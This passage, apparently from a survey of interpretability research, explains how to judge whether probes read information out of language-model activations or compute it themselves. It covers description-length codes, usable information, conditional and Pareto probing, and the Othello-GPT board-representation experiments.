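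A model's predictions depend heavily on the current word, so any probe that relies on word identity will find directions that affect those predictions. Without the subtraction, this would look like evidence that the model uses parts of speech.

Other researchers prefer to make memorising impossible. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) study why language models often can't count the letters in a word. They train linear probes to read the correct count from the models' activations. They chose not to use control tasks, and instead split the data so that no test word occurs in training. Pimentel and colleagues' formula shows that a dictionary can only guess the most common answer when every test word is new.

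A split of this kind rules out a probe that has memorised words, but not one that has learned to do the task. A linear probe can also count well. If the activations contained one signal for each place in the word, switched on when that place holds a "p", the probe could count the p's by adding the signals, even if the network had never counted them. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models frequently compute the right count internally and then suppress it. Their probes show that the count is easy to read from the activations, but the claim that the models computed it needs support from their other experiments, in which they overwrite activations and watch how the answer changes.

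Many papers now rely on linearity as the safeguard against a probe learning the task itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) cites Hewitt and Liang for the view that linear probes are simple enough to read a state instead, and puts its control tasks in an appendix. Hewitt and Liang's results support this view only in part. Linear probes were the most selective they tried, but their linear probe still learned 71% of the random tags.

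The study examines the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. The researchers copy activations from that reasoning into a run where the model must answer at once, and label each activation vector by whether copying it makes the answer correct. A linear probe predicts these labels on unseen questions with an average score of 0.84 for one model and 0.80 for another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

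The researchers then built a direction for each question from that question's own labelled vectors, and turned the model's activations towards it. Across 25 tasks, this raised one model's accuracy from 46% to 85%. But labelling the vectors requires knowing the right answer to the question. When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy fell back to 46%. A map made separately for each question using its right answer is closer to the labels on the waterfall than a probe is, so the improvement can't show by itself that the model already had the answer.

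### A probe that never sees a right answer

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the debate about probes only seems to have gone quiet, because the same question has come back under other names, for instance in work on the linear representation hypothesis. A probe can learn the task because its training includes correct answers. To avoid this, they propose training the language model further with rewards unrelated to correctness.

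The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewards normally go to correct answers, but here a random process assigns them, and the researchers prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are right. If the model still improves at arithmetic, the rewards can't have taught it arithmetic.

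They compared two versions of one model, saved at the end of its main training and shortly after the start of a later stage that used more specialised text. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 percentage points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the answers came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. In the best run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%.

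The averages summarize the results better than that best run does, and the paper's own definition of what a model can reach uses an expected value. Picking the best of 16 runs by their test scores reveals some information about the answers, but at most 4 bits (log₂ 16 = 4), which is far too little to supply the answers to a test of arithmetic problems. So the ability to reach 80% must come mostly from the model and from the wording of the questions. The wording matters. When the researchers replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run rose above 23%.

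This removes the correct labels that worried Hewitt and Liang, but it changes what the experiment measures, because 500 steps of reinforcement learning alter the network's weights and a probe does not. A good result shows that the network was close to being able to do arithmetic, just as network A is one layer away from computing XOR. It doesn't show whether the network was already doing arithmetic before the training.

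## Charging the probe for its description: minimum description length and usable information

Training a model with random rewards keeps the right answers from it, but also changes the network under study. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov leave the network unchanged. They train a probe on correct labels, as usual, but include how much it had to learn in its score. A probe that only reads out a property should have little to learn, while one that computes the property itself will usually have more.

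### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for a long list of words. Alice also has the correct part-of-speech tags and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag probability p, a standard coding method lets her send that tag in −log₂ p bits. A correct tag takes 1 bit if the probe gives it probability 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. The total over all the words is the probe's cross-entropy, the error that training already reduces.

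But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe. She must either send it to him or arrange for him to build the same one, and the bits this takes count toward the codelength. This follows the minimum description length principle, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. Under this principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself.

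Pimentel and colleagues had shown that an ideal probe finds the same information in any network that keeps its sentences distinct. The uncertainty an ideal probe has left about the labels is therefore the same for every such network, and the codelength can't be shorter than that on average. Any difference between two such networks' codelengths comes from how hard it is to reach that lower bound with the actual probe.

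### The online code

With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree beforehand on its architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure. She sends a first block of labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to code the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and pₛ is the probe trained on the first tₛ labels, the codelength is

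t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ log₂ pₛ(labels tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁),

where s runs from 1 to S − 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, with blocks ending at 10, 100 and 1,000. Two networks, P and Q, give the following costs in bits:

| Labels | How Alice codes them | Cost with P | Cost with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | One bit each | 10 | 10 |
| 11 to 100 | Probe trained on 10 labels | 90 × 0.9 = 81 | 90 × 0.1 = 9 |
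| 101 to 1,000 | Probe trained on 100 labels | 900 × 0.5 = 450 | 900 × 0.02 = 18 |
| All | | 541 | 37 |

After training on all 1,000 labels, the two probes may be equally accurate on new data, so an ordinary probing study would report no difference between them. The online code shows that P's probe needed hundreds of labels to reach that accuracy, while Q's needed about ten.

One can split each total into the bits needed to encode the labels with the finished probe and the bits needed to learn the probe. If both finished probes would need 0.02 bits per label, the labels take 20 bits either way, which leaves 521 bits for learning P's probe and 17 for learning Q's. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this remainder as the area between the learning curve and its final level, so a simple model is one that learns quickly. The remainder is also called the regret. It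 can't be negative in classical settings where each model is the best fit to the data so far, according to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), but neural probes have no such guarantee.

The totals also depend on where the blocks end. If Alice's first block ended at label 100 instead of 10, P would need 550 bits and Q 118, so Q's advantage would shrink from a factor of 15 to a factor of 5. Voita and Titov limit this effect by making the first block 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling the amount sent at each step.

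The code gives a sensible result for the earlier parity example. If a network copies 20 bits and the probe has no built-in assumptions about the pattern, the label for each new combination takes a full bit to send, so the probe saves nothing over sending the labels directly. If one unit already holds the parity, the probe needs only a few examples to find it.

### The variational code

The variational code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe. In its simplest form, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. Voita and Titov's probe has about 2 million weights, which take 66 million bits at 32 bits each. Their data had 950,028 words and 45 possible tags, so sending the tags without a model takes only 5.2 million bits. Sending every weight at full precision therefore takes far more bits than the probe could save.

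Most of those digits don't matter, though, so Alice can describe each weight as a range of acceptable values. She and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β. The codelength is

KL(β‖α) + the average over β of Σ −log₂ p(correct label).

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution over the weights, β, from the prior, α. Suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the probe works equally well with any value from that curve, β can equal α and the weight adds no bits. If β has to narrow to a standard deviation of 0.5 around 0, the weight adds about 0.46 bits. At a standard deviation of 0.001, it adds about 9.2 bits. Training minimises the whole sum, so it makes a weight precise only if the precision saves more bits on the labels than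 it adds. The version Voita and Titov chose also removes units that save fewer bits than they add.

### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's data, using the control task in which each word type gets a random tag. They took the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which had low selectivity in the original study. The codelengths are in thousands of bits, from the online code:

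| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, as expected, since a random tag depends only on the word while a real one sometimes depends on the sentence. The random tags still had longer codes, because the probe had to learn a separate fact about each word to get them right. On the LSTM layers, the codes for the random tags were five to six times as long as those for the real ones. Voita and Titov write that codes for random tags are at least twice as long throughout, but on the word vectors they are only 1.7 times as long with the online code and 1.6 times as long with the variational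 one.

The variational code takes 85 thousand bits for the real tags on the first LSTM layer and 470 thousand for random ones, close to the online figures. Training also prunes the probe. For the real tags, it left 664 of the 1,024 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, or about 40,000 weights. For the random tags, it left 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 weights. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for a suitably small probe, but here training determines the size.

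Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units each. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten designs, but the random tags always had the longer codelength. Across the designs, the codelength for real tags on the first LSTM layer stayed between 87 and 96 thousand bits. Changing the probe's random starting weights could also change which of the two LSTM layers had the higher accuracy (97.48% against 97.31% in one run, 97.38% against 97.48% in another), but their codelengths stayed well apart.

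This stability holds only for the real tags. On the same layer, the online code for random tags ranged from 477 to 790 thousand bits, and it was shortest for a large probe. A probe with 50 hidden units can't memorise all the words, so it makes many mistakes, which lengthen the code. The code doesn't penalise size as such, so a larger probe can have a shorter code.

### Untrained layers

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy whose LSTM layers had random weights. The copy kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so the comparison isolates the layers that combine words with their context. The table shows online codelengths for five of their seven tasks, again in thousands of bits. The last column gives the saving in codelength from adding the untrained layer to the word vectors, as a share of the saving from adding the trained one.

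| Task | Word vectors | Untrained first layer | Trained first layer | Untrained share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 175 | 106 | 74 | 68% |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% |
| Role of a phrase in the action (agent and so on) | 381 | 365 | 212 | 9% |
| Whether two phrases mean the same thing or person | 60 | 65 | 51 | None |

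Training shortened the code on every one of these tasks. For part of speech, accuracy was similar, at 95.7% for the untrained layer and 97.8% for the trained one, but the untrained layer's code was about 50% longer. On the two simplest tasks, the untrained layer still achieved most of the saving in bits, presumably because even random weights mix in information about neighbouring words. Voita and Titov compare compression ratios instead, and by that measure the untrained layer's gain on these two tasks is less than half of the trained layer's. Both measures use the same codelengths, so how much credit training gets depends partly on the choice of scale.

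One exception is the second layer on the task about whether two phrases mean the same thing. The trained layer had a longer variational code than its untrained counterpart (56.8 against 54.3 thousand bits), though it was more accurate.

Codelengths remain in use. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues present them as a response to the problem of powerful probes, and describe a property as "more encoded" if a simpler probe can extract it. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses codelengths because accuracy depends too much on the probe's settings. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses an online code that updates the probe after every ten examples, which is close to encoding the labels one at a time.

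*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) notes that a probe's accuracy often reaches its ceiling early in a language model's training and then no longer shows changes in the model. The paper adds a second measure, the critical level of noise in each layer, and finds that it continues to distinguish stages of training on probes for moral judgements. Noise tolerance and codelength can disagree, since a probe might learn a property from ten examples and still lose it when a little noise is added. The paper leaves open whether its result extends to other kinds of probe.

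### Information that a limited reader can use

Codelengths measure how much a probe must learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues approached the same problem by changing the definition of information, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Shannon's mutual information assumes a reader who can do any computation. They replace this reader with a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss, −log₂ p, that any member of V can achieve when it predicts Y without seeing the activations, and let H_V(Y | R) be the lowest it can achieve when it sees them. The usable information is the drop:

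I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

For any prediction that a member of the family V can make, V must also contain a predictor that makes the same prediction regardless of the activations. This guarantees that the drop is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

For the two XOR networks, let V be the linear probes that output probabilities, with all four inputs equally likely. Without the activations, the best prediction gives each answer probability ½, for a loss of 1 bit. Network B's third unit holds the XOR, so a linear probe can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0, and the usable information is 1 bit. No linear probe on network A does better than one that ignores both units, so the usable information is 0. The mutual information between the activations and the XOR is 1 bit in both networks.

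The result for A depends on the exact family V. A threshold gets three of A's four cases right. Suppose V allows such thresholds, with a separate probability on each side of the cut-off. The best one separates (0, 0) from the other three inputs. It assigns probability 1 to the correct answer for (0, 0) and probability ⅔ to XOR = 1 for the rest, so its average loss is 0.69 bits. The usable information rises from 0 to 0.31 bits, although both families consist of "linear" probes.

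Computation can increase usable information, although it can't increase ordinary information. For a linear probe, two copied bits have no usable information about their XOR, but the activations that B's OR and AND units compute from them have one full bit. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, which concerns a reader with no limits on what it can compute. Such a reader could apply the OR and AND steps itself, so it gains nothing when the network applies them first. A linear probe can't apply them, so the network's computation is useful to it. In general, processing can't increase usable information if V already contains every predictor that applies the processing and then reads the result.

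Xu and colleagues point out that an encrypted text has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because mutual information ignores limits on computation. For a family of ordinary language-processing programs, however, the encrypted text has almost no usable information about the topic, and decrypting it creates usable information. Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy and recovering them from the product is believed to be hard, so a family of fast programs can predict the product from the primes much better than the primes from the product.

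Usable information can also be easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure accurately for activations with hundreds of dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that if V isn't too flexible, an estimate of usable information from samples is probably close to the true value, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The guarantee weakens as V gets more flexible.

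Mao and colleagues use the idea to explain what training gives a model. The answer to an arithmetic problem follows from the question, so an ideal reader has no uncertainty about it, and training can't add information in Shannon's sense. But training can make the answer easier for a limited reader to extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to comparisons between networks, where two representations may contain the same information but differ in how much of it a later stage can use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the drop can be negative when computed for a single example instead of as an average, which means the input led the predictor to a worse guess on that example.

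### Subtracting what the words already give

Comparisons of usable information are still misleading when a probe succeeds mostly by recognising words. Subtracting a baseline score, as the gain over fastText did, can also mislead. In the earlier example, where one word in ten has two equally likely tags, suppose a network's activations record which of the two is right and nothing else. The word vectors leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty per word. The activations alone leave much more, so the subtraction gives a negative number, even though the activations hold exactly the information the word vectors lack.

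In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) solved this by training one probe on the word vector joined to the activations and another on the word vector joined to a row of zeros. They then subtracted the first probe's loss from the second's, so a positive result means the activations helped. In the example above, the difference is the full 0.1 bits.

By the older method, ELMo's first LSTM layer had 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors, and its second had 0.16. With conditional probing the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the apparent decline was half as large. This largely confirms Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the second layer only seemed worse because word identity was harder to read there. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers above its word vectors, the part-of-speech information that the words don't supply also persisted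 into deeper layers than the older method suggested. Conditioning on the word vectors didn't change the trend for names of people and places or for the sentiment of a sentence.

Conditional probing removes the credit for memorising a dictionary, because the comparison probe can memorise the same dictionary. It still gives credit for memorising combinations of neighbouring words, which Zhang and Bowman thought explained their untrained network's high score.

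### Reporting the whole trade-off

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued in *Pareto Probing* that judging a probe by accuracy alone or by simplicity alone leads to absurd results. Choosing the most accurate probe amounts to building the best possible tagger, whatever the network contributes. Choosing the simplest probe favours a one-hot vector as the representation, because a simple probe can do little more than look up the word.

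"Pareto Probing" proposes reporting the frontier of Pareto-optimal probes, those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. On network A, a linear threshold gets 75% and a lookup table gets 100%, so the frontier runs through both. On B, the threshold already gets 100%. B's frontier is therefore higher than A's for simple probes and equal to it for complex ones, which shows where the network helped. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes it in one number, but the paper warns against reporting that number without the curve.

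They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, which measures the matrix's size. For other probes, they shuffled the labels at random and recorded how well the probe could memorise its training set. Their experiments covered five languages, with up to 100 probes for each combination of language, task and activations.

In part-of-speech tagging, with probe complexity measured by the nuclear norm, fastText's fixed word vectors and the one-hot vectors beat BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity. One-hot vectors only identify the word, so it would be strange to conclude that they encode more grammar than BERT. Pimentel and colleagues blame the task, since a dictionary built from the training labels gets 86% of the English tags right. They therefore tried dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the grammatical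 parent of every word in a sentence. On this task, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for a random vector for each word. In Marathi, BERT's was 0.25, slightly below fastText's 0.27.

Random vectors also scored almost as well as fastText in English, which suggests that much of the frontier is due to the probe and the words. The curve shows the trade-off, but measuring what the network added still requires subtracting a baseline.

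### A probe shaped like an attention head

A different way to choose the family V is to copy it from the network's next component, as *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes. Tiago Pimentel and his co-authors measured usable information with a family copied from attention heads, the components of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that let the vector for one word take in information from others. For each pair of words i and j, a head computes a weight from two matrices, K and Q:

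αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the activation vectors. It then rescales the weights for each word so that they add up to 1.

The researchers trained a probe made of new K and Q matrices to predict the grammatical tree of a sentence. They scored each possible tree by multiplying the weights on its links and dividing by the total for all possible trees. An average English sentence had 31.2 bits of information about its tree, enough to pick one tree from about 2.5 billion equally likely ones. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* reports that the probe extracted up to 28.0 of these bits from BERT, and 27.7 and 25.5 from the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa. It couldn't do this from an untrained network. An earlier type of probe, which in effect forces K and Q to be equal, extracted only 23 bits, so researchers who had chosen that restriction for simplicity underestimated what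 a head could read.

Then they replaced the trained K and Q matrices with BERT's own. None of BERT's heads produced weights that looked much like grammatical trees. The heads could have extracted the grammar, but this test gives no evidence that any single head does. Several heads might extract it together, but the paper leaves this open.

For large networks, the principle can permit a probe that breaks Aaronson's rule about weak translators. A component with thousands of units may be able to solve the task from the raw input, and so may a probe of the same form. Such a probe could succeed even if the earlier layers had done none of the computation.

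### The price depends on what Alice and Bob already know

All these methods require choosing a family of probes. Voita and Titov argue that codelengths need no search for the right settings, and their results with ten designs support this for real tags. Hewitt and colleagues reply that one must still choose a family, and that the description length of a probe within it plays much the same role as the choice of V. *Pareto Probing* objects more strongly that the result depends on the prior, which a researcher can "hack" to favour any probe.

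Suppose Alice and Bob's prior for the weights is centred on an already trained English tagger that needs only the words in the sentence. The trained probe barely differs from the prior, so describing it takes almost no bits, and any network that preserves the words gets a short code. The online code has the same weakness. If Alice and Bob agree to start from the trained tagger, the codelength leaves out its training on a million sentences, because it covers only what they learn after the transmission begins.

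*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the general problem that the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another. One response is to penalize the whole class of models at once, according to how many different datasets it could fit well, but someone still has to choose the class. Voita and Titov's ten designs don't test this, because they all start with random weights, which contain no information about grammar. Starting with random weights is a reasonable convention for small probes, but it is harder to defend when the decoder is itself a language model.

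The number of bits in a probe does put a limit on what it could have memorised. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses this to argue that a probe's success must come from the network. If the labels are random coin flips and the probe's weights can hold at most P bits, then over N labels its accuracy can't exceed roughly

½ + √(P ln 2 / 2N).

With 1,000 bits and 100,000 labels, the accuracy limit is about 56%, so a probe of that size with 95% accuracy must get the answers from somewhere other than its own description. But the labels in a real task aren't coin flips, so the probe could have learned a rule that predicts them. Like the bit count for the waterfall, the bound only rules out a memorised table of answers.

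### Short descriptions and long computations

Description length doesn't measure running time either. A program that factors a number by trying every divisor can take very long to run, but Alice needs only a short message to send it to Bob. In practice, the choice of probe family limits running time, because a trained probe has a fixed architecture.

Encrypted answers can have a short description even when an online code for them is long. Suppose the company in the earlier example returns a million encrypted yes-or-no answers, and the hospital's key is 10,000 bits long. If Alice has the key, she can send it with a short decryption program, and Bob can decode every answer after receiving little more than 10,000 bits. An online code with an ordinary probe takes about a million bits, because no feasible training gets the probe to predict the answers better than chance.

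With unlimited time, the online code would be about as short as the other code. Bob could keep a list of all the keys that agree with the labels so far and predict each new label by a vote among them. Each label that takes one bit to send eliminates half the remaining keys, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ keys can be halved only 10,000 times. The two codes differ in length by a factor of 100 only because of the time it takes to search for the key.

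Voita and Titov treat their two codes as estimates of the same quantity, the strength of the regularity that links activations to labels. The codes did agree on ELMo, which they call surprising because earlier work on image recognition had found the variational code much longer. The encrypted answers show that the codes needn't agree for other probes and activations.

Usable information has the opposite problem. Its definition takes the best predictor in the family V, whether or not anyone could find it. If V contains all fast programs of up to 20,000 bits, it contains the decryption program with the right key written into it. The encrypted answers then count as fully usable, although a trained probe would recover almost nothing from them. Hewitt and colleagues mention that usable information doesn't account for how many examples the search takes, so codelengths can complement it.

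The difference between a predictor that exists and one that can be learned has become important in the debate about alignment maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) lists description length and Pareto probing among the earlier responses to the problem of overly powerful probes. Its own theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. An online code measures how hard that learning is.

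### Available information and used information

Even if the network passes all these tests, with a short code, plenty of usable information and a probe no stronger than its next layer, it may not use the property. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) and *What do your logits know?* (2026) both give this caution about probes.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tries to measure the difference. It studies cases where a model's internal state contains the right answer but its output is wrong. It defines the available information as I(V; H), the used information as I(V; Y), and the efficiency as the ratio of used to available information, where V is the correct answer, H is the model's state just before it answers, and Y is its output. A model whose state carries one bit about the answer but whose output carries 0.1 bits has an efficiency of 0.1.

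The definition uses ordinary mutual information. By Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, the available information is therefore the same for a network that has computed the answer and one that has only encoded the question, provided that different prompts produce different states. The ratio would then depend on the output alone. The researchers estimate the available information from a probe's performance, which again limits what the reader can extract and makes the measurement more meaningful than the definition. But the probe gives only a lower bound on the available information, and they also have only a lower bound on the used information, so their estimate of the ratio could be too high or too low.

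A low ratio with a simple probe is good evidence that the output doesn't reflect information that is easy to read. A high ratio is weaker evidence that the network uses that information, since the output and a readable state can agree because both depend on the same part of the prompt. In network B, if the output layer recomputed the XOR from the two copied bits, the output would match the XOR unit on every input without depending on it. Only an intervention on the unit could reveal this, because a probe would give the same readings either way.

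## An Othello-playing network and a digit-extracting network

Interventions are easiest to interpret when researchers can write down the task's hidden state exactly, because they can then predict how the output should change. In two studies of such tasks, a network trained on the board game Othello used the state that researchers decoded from it, but a network trained to extract digits didn't seem to pass on the intermediate results that probes found in it.

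### Othello from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, and working these out from the list of past moves requires tracking every flip.

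Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can move (the four central squares start full). It started with random weights and was given no rules, board or colours, so it had to learn even which squares are neighbours. The main version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another trained on championship games from a collection of about 140,000.

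On new games, the main version's top move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games doesn't explain the main version's low error rate. When the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, the network trained on the rest still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

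They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. One kind was linear, and the other had a hidden layer. The table shows the percentage of squares each got wrong, at whichever of the eight layers gave the lowest error:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

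A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on about 47% of squares. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, but the nonlinear probe recovered nearly the whole board from the main version. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

### Who worked out the board?

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 book, raises the worry that the nonlinear probe behind that result, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The moves determine the board, so by Pimentel and colleagues' argument a perfect probe could recover it from any network that keeps different games distinct.

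The untrained network is some evidence against this, since the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong when applied to it. But a trained network might store the list of moves in a form that is easier to decode than a random network's, and a probe with a hidden layer might compute the board from that list. The trained network would then be like network A in the XOR example, which only copies its input bits.

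So the researchers edited the board inside the network. They picked a square, such as one holding a white disc, and chose new contents for it. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. They did this at the latest move, at a middle layer and every layer after it, and then let the network predict. If N moves are legal on the altered board, the network's N most probable moves should be those moves. They counted each illegal move among the N, and each legal move missing from them, as an error.

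Over 1,000 test positions, the network's predictions for the altered board averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

The results for unreachable positions are much easier to explain if the network's later layers read the contents of the squares. If the activations held only a list of moves, from which the probe and the later layers each worked out the board, an edit that altered the stored moves would also change the predictions, and the test would appear to succeed. But no legal game leads to an unreachable position, so the edit can't simply have swapped in the record of another game.

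The researchers had to edit several layers because the network could undo an edit to one. In one example, they changed a disc's colour at one layer, and by the next layer the probe again showed the original colour. The network had restored it from information the edit hadn't touched, presumably the earlier moves. The probe takes no part in the network's run, so the network must have done this computation.

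### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Instead of "black" and "white", they used "mine" for discs of the player whose turn it is and "theirs" for the opponent's. These are the shares of squares that each probe got right at its best layer:

| Labels | Probe | Squares right |
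|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The reason is XOR again. Write a disc's owner as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and the turn as +1 for black and −1 for white. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

colour = owner × turn.

If the activations have a direction for the owner of each disc and another for whose turn it is, a linear probe can read both but can't multiply them, just as no linear threshold can compute XOR from network A's two copied bits. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply them. On this account, the nonlinear probe computed only one XOR per square and didn't have to replay the game.

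The linear probe's score on colours fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that knows exactly which squares are empty and guesses the colour of the others at random would be right on 53% + 47%/2, or about 76.5%, of squares. The linear probe got 75.0% in Nanda and colleagues' experiment and 79.6% in the original one. It had learned little more than which squares were occupied, which Li and colleagues note is a linear function of the list of moves.

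So the decoding map looked complicated partly because of the labels the researchers chose. The new labels are a fair choice because translating them back into colours requires only one bit, whose turn it is, which is the same for all 64 squares. That meets Aaronson's requirement that the translation be too weak to solve the problem. If translating a network's labels into the board meant working out every flip, the translation would do the computation that the researcher wanted to credit to the network.

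Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine one that calculates gravitational forces and has a unit holding the square of the distance between two objects. Squared distance may be a more natural quantity than distance here because Newton's law uses it, even though the unit seems to encode distance nonlinearly.

The linear code also made editing simpler. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer changed a disc from "theirs" to "mine" and left an average of 0.10 errors, against 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. Making an occupied square empty left 0.02 errors. Another linear probe detected which discs the latest move had flipped, and subtracting its direction for one flipped disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

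### What the moves give away

An untrained network is a weak baseline here, because its random weights scramble the moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a stronger one by training classifiers on a summary of the moves that records which player placed each disc but ignores every flip. The classifiers got 80% of the squares right, whereas linear probes on the untrained network had reached at most 73%.

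Garg calls this score the floor. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input, which is 100% for Othello because the moves determine the board. He then measures how much of the distance between the two a probe covers:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the 80% floor set by the summary without flips, so it covered (0.74 − 0.80) / 0.20, or −30%, of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. For "mine" and "theirs", the floor was 81% and the linear probe scored 99%, which covers 92% of the distance when calculated from the unrounded scores. This is good evidence that the activations include the effects of the flips in a form that is easy to read.

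The nonlinear probe for colours covered only 45% in Garg's version of the experiment. The original probe's 1.7% error rate would correspond to about 90% coverage if the two test sets were comparable, so Garg's lower figure may reflect how he trained his probes. He also doesn't test whether the network uses the board, so the case that it does still depends on the edits.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned such checks into a definition. They require the decoding map to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. An equally simple map must not be able to recover the state from the input, since the data would then already contain it, or from the output, since the task would then have forced the network to represent it. To count as causal, the state must also determine some aspect of the output. Othello-GPT's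 board does well on these conditions. Garg's floor suggests that a simple map can't recover the board from the moves, the legal moves alone don't determine it, and editing the network's representation of it changes the predictions as expected.

### Where the board isn't the whole story

If the network always computed the board before using it to predict a legal move, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer where their probes got all 64 squares right and the first where the network's top predictions were all legal. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be right.

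They suggest a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But the network still responds to the board then. Edits in the second half of the game left an average of 0.11 errors, versus 1.99 without them. The network may therefore combine several methods. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg likewise cite evidence that Othello-GPT relies on brittle heuristics as well as the board.

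*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the research as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. That's a fair description of one thing the network does, but it leaves out the late-game evidence.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the separate linear probes for the Othello board's squares are projections of a more structured code that binds squares to colours. If so, a list of independent directions lets us read the board accurately but doesn't fully describe how the network stores it.

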